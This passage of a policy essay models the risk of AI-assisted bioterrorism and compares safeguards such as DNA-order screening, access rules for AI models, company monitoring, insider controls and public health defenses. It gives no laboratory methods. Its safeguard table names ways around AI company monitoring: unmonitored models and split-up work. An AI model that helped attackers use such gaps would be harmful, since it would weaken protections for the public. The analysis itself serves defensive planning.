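Amodei thinks the ability and the wish to start a plague have rarely gone together. Righetti's attempt rates seem to contradict him. In the baseline, the people best able to make a virus are ten times as likely to try as science graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else.

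But Amodei is writing about who wants to kill on a large scale, while R counts those who would try to do it with a virus. Suppose one in a million trained biologists wants to kill on a large scale, and 30 percent of those would try to make a virus in a given year. Suppose ten in a million other people want to, but only one in a thousand of those would try a virus, because the rest expect to fail. The yearly attempt rates are then 0.3 and 0.01 per million, the same as in Righetti's baseline, even though wanting to kill on this scale is ten times as common among people without the training.

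Righetti's reasons for the biologists' higher rate fit this reading. Biologists are more aware that the option exists, and people are more willing to attempt what they think they can do. He also mentions Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case. Both he and Amodei have little evidence, because there are so few cases. Axios also quotes Amodei as writing that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so he isn't claiming that educated people are harmless.

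So the claims don't conflict, but together they suggest that the AI-assisted estimate could be too low. If many people have wanted to try but held back only because they expected to fail, AI could raise their attempt rate far more than the biologists'. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate for the two less expert groups. If AI raised both groups to the biologists' 0.3 per million, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 7 percent instead of 1 percent. That assumption is extreme because most people who want to kill would still find a gun or a truck easier, but nobody has good evidence on how much the rate would rise.

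Impatience, by contrast, lowers L. Amodei called it a flimsy protection, but it has a large effect in Righetti's model. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who put in one month of work, roughly 1/*t* would still be working after *t* months, which means about a third at three months, a sixth at six months and a twelfth at a year. His evidence includes bomb plots and a survey of experts, with diets and gym memberships as a rough check. The survey answers imply that, without AI, people who persist for at least a year would account for 63 percent of the science graduates who succeed. AI that only helps these patient people would therefore change less than AI that gets results within the first three to six months, before most attackers give up.

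### What moves the result

R is probably the weakest number in the model. Righetti and a colleague looked for past attackers with science degrees who might have used an epidemic virus if they could have, and found about two in 30 years. That gave a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. Righetti also considered plots to assassinate American presidents, and counted about 32 in 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. He chose an estimate between these for science graduates, 0.03 per million. Many of the people he surveyed gave far higher rates, which he discounted because he suspected they had misunderstood the question. Police and intelligence agencies know about foiled plots that never became public, so they could probably narrow this range more than any outside researcher.

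Two changes can raise the risk much more together than either does alone. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 percent, Righetti's model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If it raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, the model would give fewer than 33,000. Both changes together would give more than 100,000. In his AI-assisted case, keeping the attempt rates unchanged would lower the yearly chance from 1.1 percent to about 0.7 percent.

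When the risk is small, halving any factor in the product halves the estimate. A safeguard that halves the chance of getting materials lowers the estimate as much as one that halves the number of attempts or the number of deaths. An assessor therefore can't use the arithmetic to choose which limit to strengthen. The choice depends on what each safeguard costs, how reliably it works, and whether it would fail in the same circumstances as the others.

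It also depends on whom the safeguard affects, because the total is a sum over three groups. The table uses the central values above.

| Safeguard halves the risk from | Cut in total risk, baseline | Cut in total risk, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates only | 38% | 10% |
| Everyone except those biologists | 12% | 40% |
| All three groups | 50% | 50% |

In the baseline, the biologists are about a fifth of the people who could do it but account for about three quarters of the risk. With AI, the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newcomers are less likely to try, and the biologists' share of the risk falls to about a fifth. This would be a reason to spend first on vetting and supervising trained staff if AI gives novices little help, and on controls that affect outsiders if it gives them a lot. The percentages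 depend on the attempt rates, which are mostly judgment, but the biologists' share would fall with any AI that helps novices more than experts.

Even a low estimate of the risk can justify substantial spending on safeguards. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, the figure an American disaster agency uses, and so puts the extra 12,000 deaths a year in the AI-assisted case at about $100 billion. At the bottom of the baseline range, 146 deaths a year, a safeguard that halved the risk would still be worth about $640 million annually. A cheap measure such as checking the customers of DNA companies could easily be worth its cost if it did halve the risk. Measures that slow research for thousands of honest scientists are harder to justify at the low end of that range.

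### When safeguards fail together

Suppose two safeguards each stop 90 percent of attackers. If they fail independently, 10 percent of attackers get past the first and a tenth of those get past the second, so 1 percent get through. But if one attacker in ten is careful enough to beat both safeguards and the other nine can't beat either, 10 percent get through, because the second safeguard stops nobody who got past the first.

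Real attackers are somewhere between these cases. Righetti allows for this in O, which he raised for novices because anyone who can do the laboratory work is probably also better than most people at everything else. The problem gets worse if the same AI model defeats several safeguards. A model that teaches laboratory skill may also help its user avoid suspicion, so losing one protection makes losing the other more likely.

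This favors safeguards that work in different ways. A filter on a hosted AI model and a check on DNA orders both depend on recognizing a dangerous request. Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks work regardless of how the attacker learned to make the virus or who sold him the materials.

### Which safeguard for which attacker

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) is an October news article about a report that RAND published in August (RRA4999-1, lead author Steph Guerra). The report proposes nine defenses, which control dangerous information, control materials, detect misuse, or deter people from trying. It also sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources up to a state whose AI and biology are nearly as good as America's. A lone attacker may be easier to block than a state but harder to deter.

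RAND considers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. That means at least 150 million deaths, based on the COVID-19 estimates Righetti cites, while his own threshold is 10,000. His model and RAND's report therefore complement rather than confirm each other. A measure that works against a state trying to kill hundreds of millions of people may not be the best use of money against a lone attacker who could at most start an ordinary epidemic.

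The table compares five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Factor it lowers | Against an outsider | Against a state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | O | Strong if nearly all suppliers take part and report | Weak, since a state can make its own DNA | New designs that aren't on any list |
| Rules on access to AI models | L | Useful for a limited time | Weak | Open-weight models catch up |
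| Monitoring by AI companies | O | Good at catching careless people | May reveal a program but can't stop it | Unmonitored models, split-up work |
| Controls on trusted insiders | R and O | None, unless he gets a job inside | None, if the institution itself is the attacker | Inattentive colleagues |
| Public health defenses | E and D | Limit the deaths | Limit the deaths and may deter | Slow and expensive to build |

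Against an outsider, the strongest case is for strengthening the screening of DNA orders. Screening controls a physical product that a chatbot can't supply, it affects all three of Righetti's groups, and a company that reports a suspicious order may stop the attacker for good. But screening depends on lists of known dangers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that such lists won't be enough once novel organisms are fairly easy to design. According to ScholarPeer, researchers have already used free protein-design software to produce variants that screening tools didn't reliably catch, and then fixed the gap. The designers of screening tools will have to keep fixing such gaps, and can do so only after somebody finds them.

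Rules on access to AI models may give us less than a year before open-weight models catch up, while RAND's hardest defenses would take more than four years to build. We would therefore start on those defenses too late if we waited for proof that novices can use AI to make a virus. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building the layers of defense now, before the danger is undeniable.

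Guerra also wants to limit access to the most dangerous biological data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposed tiered system that would still let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Companies already keep much of their data private, so the change would mostly affect universities and research institutes. It would slow some research, and people have already copied much of the public data.

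Monitoring could become much more useful if companies combined what they see. Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous, and an AI company's filter flags half of the dangerous customers and one in a thousand of the harmless ones. Only about one flagged customer in 2,000 is then dangerous. If a DNA company's check is equally good, and its false alarms are independent of the AI company's, about one in five of the customers whom both companies flag is dangerous. The police could investigate those. The real share would be lower because an honest virologist would often set off both alarms, but RAND makes the same general point that signs that look like noise to each company may form a pattern when combined. The drawback is that more people would see private conversations and confidential orders.

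None of this would stop a state for long. A state has laboratories, trained staff and time, so L and O are already high. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases in which scientists had hidden their countries from Anthropic. The remaining options are to make a state less willing to attack and to limit the damage if it does. CNAS (2024) observes that states have been unlikely to launch large biological attacks because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A disease that spreads can also reach the country that released it. This restraint may not last. Amodei expects advances in biology to make more selective attacks possible.

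States have more to lose than a loner who expects to die, because an enemy that can show where the disease came from can retaliate against them. They may also be less inclined to attack if good vaccines and quick detection would limit the harm. Axios reports that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence for this reason. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, bases a national strategy for the United States on a similar idea. A person who wants to kill at random is less likely to weigh these defenses, but the same vaccines would still save lives. They would also help in natural epidemics, which makes them easier to justify than a safeguard that is useful only if somebody attacks.

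Feasibility may decide between measures that seem equally good in theory. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) identifies measures that score well on both feasibility and impact. Its shortlist includes better enforcement of the rules that already cover dangerous materials and equipment, checks on a design's records before anyone makes the DNA, and better ways to detect an outbreak and trace its source. Enforcing existing rules is probably the quickest of these. Several of RAND's defenses would be weaker if the United States acted alone, presumably because an attacker can order from abroad.

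Against an outsider, the best pair of limits to strengthen is probably DNA screening with reporting, which lowers the chance of an attack, and public health defenses, which limit the harm if screening fails. Against a state, public health defenses matter much more than screening with reporting. Insider controls are a high priority wherever trained people already have dangerous material, because an insider can get past most of the other safeguards.

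### Common errors

The experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step would stop every attempt, or that removing one would make success certain. They therefore disagree with both skeptics, who see nothing to worry about because novices lack laboratory skill, and alarmists, who think disaster is near because AI may supply that skill. Many of the experts compared the defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that an attacker gets through only where the holes line up. Righetti's estimate supports their view. Even with eleven times as many capable people, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1 percent, which is alarming but far from certain.

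An assessor can also go wrong by relying on old results, because even a careful study of AI, like Active Site's, can be out of date before it is published. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had AI, and that the results changed within months as new generations of models came out. In computer intrusion, one generation of OpenAI's models never got through the hardened test network and the next always did. Righetti's reviewers made their forecasts in March and April 2025. An assessor should record which models each input is based on and check whether the conclusion would still hold with a better model. The opposite mistake is to assume that when a model scores higher on tests, the people who use it improve by as much. The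 laboratory trial gave good reason to doubt this.

An assessor can easily count one barrier twice by accident, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. Righetti's O already includes today's DNA screening, so screening should lower the estimate further only if it improves. His L already allows for people who give up, so an assessor who also lowers R because loners are impatient counts impatience twice.

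Double counting is hardest to spot when R comes from the historical record. Few people have ever tried to start an epidemic, and one likely reason is that they expected to fail. A low historical R therefore already reflects some of the difficulty of the laboratory work, and multiplying it by a low L counts that difficulty twice. This does little harm in the baseline if R refers only to people who have the ability, as it does in Righetti's model. But if AI makes the work easier, an assessor who raises L and leaves R at its historical value is assuming that nobody will notice the change and decide to try.
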